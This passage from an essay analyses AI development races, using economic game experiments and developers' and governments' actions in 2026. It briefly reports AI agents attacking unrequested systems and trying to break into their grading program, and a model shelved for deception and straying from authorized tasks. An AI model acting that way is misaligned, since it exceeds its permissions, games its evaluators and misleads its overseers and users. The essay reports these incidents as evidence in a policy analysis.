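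### Warnings that narrow the range

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell let some groups learn more halfway through the game, whereas groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment faced the same uncertainty throughout. The 240 participants played a version of Milinski and colleagues' game in which players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

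A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 had no effect. A narrower range, $108 to $132, led players to contribute much more. Their groups' chance of avoiding disaster was more than double that of groups that got no warning, but this difference was not statistically significant. Tan argues that a race already under way gives each side reason to expect the other to continue. The groups in this experiment had also played half the game under one set of expectations, but they could still change their behavior when the new information was precise enough.

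*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a later experiment by the same researchers, with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, or 200 per group. The experiment tested warnings that the dangerous threshold was also closer than players had thought, so they would have to contribute more to avoid crossing it.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 100 tokens | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
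|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | |
| Exactly 150 | | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then a warning of 135 to 165 | | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then a warning of 145 to 155 | | 36% |

The warnings made players contribute more in the second half. But the groups had given too little in the first half, and they reached 150 tokens about as often as groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 throughout. Even knowing the exact target helped less when the target was demanding. When players had to give up three quarters of their money instead of half, over a third of the groups failed.

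### What an unknown threshold means for AI

Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, and no available test could locate it to within a few percent. Read literally, these experiments suggest that developers who all want to stay below that level will exceed it anyway, because each further step adds only a little to the danger. Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulated groups also did worse when their target varied.

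But the comparison depends on the stakes. Barrett and Dannenberg's players lost about 16 times the net cost of one expensive chip. By the same formula, a developer that expects to lose thousands of times as much in a catastrophe as it gains from the next step could tolerate a range thousands of steps wide.

Capability also differs from poker chips in that developers can advance one step at a time and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose a single developer gains 1 from each step, but one of the next 100 steps, each equally likely, will make it lose control, for a loss of 50. The first step carries a 1% risk, an expected loss of 0.5, so the developer takes it. Each safe step leaves fewer steps that could be the fatal one, so the risk of the next step rises. After 50 safe steps the risk reaches 2%, the expected loss equals the gain, and the developer stops, having accepted a 50% chance of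 disaster.

If the developer thought it would lose 90 by losing control, it would stop after ten steps and accept only a 10% chance of disaster. If it knew that the 51st step was fatal, it would take 50 steps at no risk, however much it feared disaster, as long as the loss exceeded the value of one step. Fear and knowledge would both restrain it, but only knowledge would let it get most of the benefit without the danger. A rival would make matters worse because the developer would also have to consider whether the rival would take the next step if it stopped.

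Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the warnings that Hurlstone and colleagues studied. They could help developers coordinate if they sufficiently narrowed the uncertainty about where the danger begins, but a test that only confirms that danger lies somewhere ahead may change little. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold remains uncertain, countries need some way to enforce restraint, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Hurlstone and colleagues, however, cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players who knew a threshold existed, but not exactly where, contributed more than players who faced no threshold.

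### An AI race with a private risk

Unlike all these games, Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a prize for coming first. Pairs of online participants played rival companies in a technology race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while each round paid at most 2.4 points.

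Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all that player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the treatment's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. The next table shows average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Kind of game |
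|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Racing suits both |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Assurance game |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose the safe option more often at 90% than at 60%. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both treatments, and a test on all rounds showed no difference (*t* = −0.01, *p* = 1). Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

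The researchers then added the 10% treatment, in which players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. This rate differed significantly from those in the other two treatments in simple comparisons (*p* = 0.03 and 0.02). But the researchers collected these data later and from a different mix of people, with South Africans making up 69% of participants at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the treatments no longer differed significantly.

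The regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. They are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned to test these relationships. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. Its coefficient was 0.640 (*p* = 0.001), or 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) when the model also accounts for the player's own first move. A coefficient of 0.640 multiplies the odds by 1.9, so a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe option has about a 65% chance if the rival has just chosen it.

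The paper's title emphasizes the effect of falling behind, for which the evidence is weaker. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) with the first move included and −0.238 (*p* = 0.11) without it. Taken at face value, the first figure means that being one step behind raises a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%, but only if both players chose the safe option in the previous round. If a player had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe rival, being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. In simpler regressions that did not combine position with previous choices, players who were ahead also chose the unsafe option slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

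Another analysis, of a type the researchers had planned in advance, gives 0.282 for the rival's last move (*p* = 0.057) and −0.286 for race position (*p* = 0.064). There is therefore fairly good evidence that players respond to an unsafe rival, and it is plausible, but less well supported, that falling behind makes them reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that neither finding proves cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

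### Why the results can differ

In both Milinski and colleagues' experiment and Fernández Domingos and Han's, players were least cooperative when the risk was 10%, where restraint made little sense. At higher risks, Milinski and colleagues found that players responded to the level of risk, while Fernández Domingos and Han found that they didn't, but the two experiments tested different ranges. For Milinski and colleagues' players, reaching the target was barely worthwhile at 50% and clearly worthwhile at 90%. The players in the racing experiment were in an assurance game at both 60% and 90%, so the best choice for a player who never changes course still depended on the rival.

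The experiments also measured different outcomes. A group of six either reaches €120 or doesn't, so if everyone gives slightly more, a narrow failure can become a success. The share of unsafe choices in the race has no such threshold, so a small change in behaviour would change it only slightly.

The prize matters too. A player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival ended the race with about 5 points, whatever the risk. In Milinski and colleagues' groups, a member who gave more than the others still benefited fully if the group succeeded, and others could make up for a member who gave nothing. In a two-player race, nobody can compensate for an unsafe rival. Many players seem to have copied their rival's last move, which is the natural reply.

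A setback in the race wiped out only the earnings of the player who suffered it. In theory this should favour restraint, yet more than half of the choices at a maximum risk of 90% were unsafe. However, a player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback, so falling behind offered protection that it would not offer in a shared catastrophe. If one setback wiped out both players' earnings, a safe player facing an unsafe rival at a maximum risk of 90% would expect 0.5 points instead of 5, while matching the rival would still bring about 7. Against an unsafe rival, playing safe becomes the better choice once the maximum risk exceeds 92% if the risk is private, but if the risk is shared, playing unsafe remains better at every level below 100%.

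One experiment compared shared and private risk directly, though without a race or a threshold. Vesely and Wengström, in *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, had 160 people in groups of four divide tokens between themselves and a group project. In the risky treatments, each round's investments had a 25% chance of paying four times as much and otherwise paid nothing. One treatment drew each player's outcome separately, and the other used a single draw for the whole group. Players gave about 3 more tokens out of 20 under either kind of risk than under none, with no significant difference between the two kinds. However, the players could not change the risk, and shared danger is a strategic problem for AI developers because their actions affect the risk they face.

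### A race and a shared catastrophe together

No published experiment appears to have put players in a race for a prize, exposed them all to the same catastrophe and varied its probability. Fernández Domingos and Han list the lack of a collective risk among the limitations of their study.

In the closest experiment, Mokos and colleagues had 288 people play a ten-round threshold game in 48 groups of six. In the standard version, players in a group that missed its target kept half of what they had left. In the competitive version, the two richest players kept 90%, the next two 50% and the two poorest 10%, so those who had given the most to prevent the disaster lost the largest share when it came. Groups reached the target 75% of the time without competition and 50% of the time with it, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135).

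This contest rewards being richest only if the disaster happens. Players could even end up with more by letting it happen. If nobody gave anything and all six players tied for richest, each would keep 90%, or 2,700 units, though the researchers did not spell out the rule on ties. A group that shared the cost of the target equally kept only 1,500 each. Only 6 of the 144 players in the competitive version gave nothing throughout. That restraint is encouraging, but the result is weak evidence about a race in which disaster would ruin the winner as well. The size of the loss also never varied between groups, as a test of greater fear would require.

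Language models would be poor substitutes for people or companies in such a race, though they could play thousands of rounds cheaply. Huynh and colleagues had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, play Milinski and colleagues' game at risks from zero to certainty. Their tests covered 3,950 games in all. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share of the target at every risk above zero, and four also contributed at zero risk, when giving could only cost them money. Several correctly identified which choice paid better at each level of risk but kept contributing the same amount. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk. These results are evidence of how the models behave as agents, but a company's decision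 to race or hold back depends on investors, rivals and governments, which the models in this game did not have.

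## What AI developers and governments have done as their stated fears grew

AI companies' public response to catastrophe risk has mostly been talk, which is weak evidence for either prediction. A developer in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would gladly endorse a rule that bound everyone. A sacrifice made while rivals remain free to race is stronger evidence, because a developer has little reason to make one unless it thinks its own restraint will lower the danger, persuade rivals to follow, or benefit it in some other way.

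### Fear as a reason to enter the race

Fear of AI helped create two of the leading companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google had better do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Altman's premise that the rival will go ahead regardless is what makes racing rational in Tan's model.

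Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, gives a different reason for starting a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thought the chance of disaster depended on how developers build AI, rather than being fixed. He therefore believed a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety techniques and making rivals compete on safety for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which would be an argument for going first.

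He also concedes that, although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong essay, is harsher. It infers from the company's conduct that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. The essay doubts that the lead will be even a month by then, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

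In most of the models in earlier sections, the number of developers is fixed and each one chooses how fast to go. The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that fear can also speed up a race by adding entrants. The founders may each have been right that a careful newcomer was better than leaving the field to others, but the field still ended up with more companies able to cause a disaster.

Two developers' safety policies have also allowed them to relax safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of danger. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's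 Preparedness Framework of April 2025 likewise allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Both clauses rest on the same reasoning as the zeros in the earlier table of ΔP, that joining a race adds little risk once somebody else is racing. They don't commit anyone to race, and two companies with such clauses could both keep their safeguards indefinitely, since neither clause takes effect until a rival moves first. But each company's safeguards then depend partly on what it believes about the other's, and a mistaken belief could lead both companies to loosen them.

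### The turn towards pacing

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it by the time Fudenberg and Koh wrote in September. The letter did not commit its signatories to slowing down.

Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 12 September and gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them.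 The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm just as badly behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is about the closest thing in the record to a test of how developers respond to a warning shot. Under Tan's formula, a developer that thinks itself safer than its rival will speed up after an accident at the rival's laboratory. Amodei drew the opposite lesson, at least publicly. He pointed to similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. In the formula's terms, he lowered his estimates of both his own systems' safety and his rival's, so the premium for going first need not grow. One chief executive's published reasoning can't show how developers in general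 would react, and it may not include all of his reasons.

Amodei's essay also includes an argument about timing that the models mostly leave out. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the systems of the time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control stronger ones. Trying to solve the problem then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current systems about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So by his account, both the danger and the safety benefit of each month of delay had grown.

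The plan in the September essay has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same ongoing access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, and the other two need partners.

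Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for the idea. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed and Washington called it a hoax.

### What the companies gave up

By early December, the steps under discussion ranged from things Anthropic was already doing to things that would take two governments.

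| Step | Status | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Begun | Nobody |
| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment | Nobody |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run moved from November to at least January | Under way | Nobody |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company | Amodei's proposal | Lawmakers |
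| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | OpenAI's proposal | Other AI companies |
| Common limits on the pace of progress in democracies | Amodei's proposal | Rivals and governments |
| Coordination with China | Talks held | Both governments |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

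It is disputed how much restraint these steps amount to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effects using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The six-week delay to one training run pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research and development. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic maintains it throughout the takeoff. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

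The same model gives estimates of about two months and of three and a half to five months for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants written into law. Those estimates generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Still, they measure the steps in time, which is what matters in a race.

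The mathematician Olle Häggström was blunter. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed that figure to 85 km/h. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days, minus the time saved by whatever work Anthropic's researchers do with the previous model during each wait.

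The effects of other measures are harder to express in days. Parekh says Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior capability leads. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Both measures should slow the company or reduce its revenue, and neither depends on what a rival does. But Amodei calls his voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them if a competitor pulls ahead.

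In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as its safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI acted alone, but it would have borne part of the harm itself, because a model that deceives its users is a worse product and would have brought complaints and lawsuits. Theoretical models that include private risk predict this kind of restraint, so the case is weaker evidence about how developers respond to disasters that would fall on everyone. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

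In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under their proposal, the laboratories would agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested tying the limits to a measure of intelligence called perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

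A shared number would help with one of the problems that Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed to overcome. Nobody knows where the danger begins, but companies could still agree on a limit and check who exceeds it, provided the measure is hard to cheat. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A company could then stay under the limit while its systems grew more dangerous. Neither side gave up much in the exchange, though revealing figures to a competitor is at least a small first move of the sort that Schelling recommended.

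### Speed and money over the same months

Anthropic's development sped up while its chief executive was arguing for a slower pace. METR's researchers, whom the company had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that they attributed much of the difference to help from AI itself. The estimate shows that development accelerated despite a year of growing alarm, but it appeared in early November, before the 14-day wait and the training delay, so it can't show whether those measures work.

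It is also the kind of disclosure Fudenberg and Koh recommend, but in this case rivals saw a competitor going faster. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to worry about how those rivals would respond.

Anthropic also raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that before the offering the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In the accompanying newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". That description is fair, but the offering doesn't prove the concern false, since a company that means to keep competing at a safer pace would also need capital. The new shareholders will still expect a return.

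Those shareholders did not treat the training delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced it. This is evidence against counting the delay as a large sacrifice, because the price should have fallen if investors had thought the company was giving up much of its position. They may have agreed with Lifland that the delay was short, hoped for regulation that would suit Anthropic, or thought that customers would pay for caution. A single day's trading can't show which of these explains the rise.

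### What governments put in writing

Two days after Amodei's September essay, *The New York Times* quoted President Trump on the contest: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects this and similar statements. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

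These statements are about the benefits of winning and how bad it would be for China to win. None mentions a shared catastrophe, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that fear of disaster makes governments race. They fit a simpler explanation, that governments race because they value winning highly and give the danger little weight. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could change that.

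The US government nevertheless acted on safety that month. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects it to leave the race as it was. On 3 December the White House gave the signatories until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, so the costly part had barely begun. Huang had opposed pacing two weeks before Nvidia signed, but the company sells chips for the race and could sign without giving up any sales.

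The United States and China have put few joint commitments on AI in writing. After the state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could carry a warning quickly, but the recipient would still have to decide whether to believe it, and neither government could use it to verify that the other had slowed down. When the two presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find that commitment in any of the written statements released after the talks. Neither meeting produced a published limit on the speed of AI development.

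American policy towards China also has conflicting aims. Amodei wants coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which keep advanced chips from China. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone but harder to get the laggard to join. Tight controls are therefore better suited to a plan in which the United States uses its lead for safety work than to a joint pause.

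Lifland doubts that the lead is long enough for the first plan. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. He wants the United States to pause research at once, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely. Both men fear a catastrophe, but they differ on how many years of safety work are needed and whether a halt would change what China does.

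### Why the record fits both predictions

Suppose the next step in development is worth 10 to a company but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost it 800. The expected loss is 8, so the company goes ahead. If it comes to believe that the step adds two points, the expected loss is 16 and it stops. But if the step's value has meanwhile risen to 20, the company still goes ahead. An observer who sees that the company is more frightened but moving as fast as before would wrongly conclude that fear has no effect, when the same fear would have stopped the company if the step were still worth 10.

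Something like this probably happened in 2026. The advances that alarmed Amodei also made AI more valuable, and AI's help with research made each further advance easier. Capabilities, potential rewards and fear all rose within a few months at the same few companies. No comparable company saw its potential rewards grow without its fear growing too, so the effect of fear is hard to separate from the effect of the rewards. The restraint is just as hard to interpret, because Amodei says that delay also became more useful, and because companies may have had commercial reasons for caution.

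Critics suspect a business motive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Fudenberg and Koh mention others who warn that intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits. Karpf notes that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow. The leading company would lose its lead by slowing down alone but keep it under a rule that slows everyone equally, so it has a reason to want such a rule even if AI poses no danger.

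The details of Amodei's proposal partly address this. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small newcomers, though it would apply to them just as they became serious rivals. It would also let states pass stricter laws, leave companies fully liable for harm caused by their carelessness, and let the government block a company's internal training as well as its releases. A firm that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for these three provisions.

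Self-interest doesn't count against the hopeful prediction, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down purely for profit. The test is whether Anthropic would want the same rules if it thought AI was harmless, and its proposals can't show that. The steps it has taken alone are better evidence because they narrow its lead, but only by days or weeks, according to Lifland's estimates.

Karpf accepts that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish them, and METR can't punish Anthropic. The November essay partly answers Karpf's objection by proposing evaluators required by law and a government with the power to say no. Until a legislature passes such a law, each company can decide for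 itself how much to give up because of its fears.
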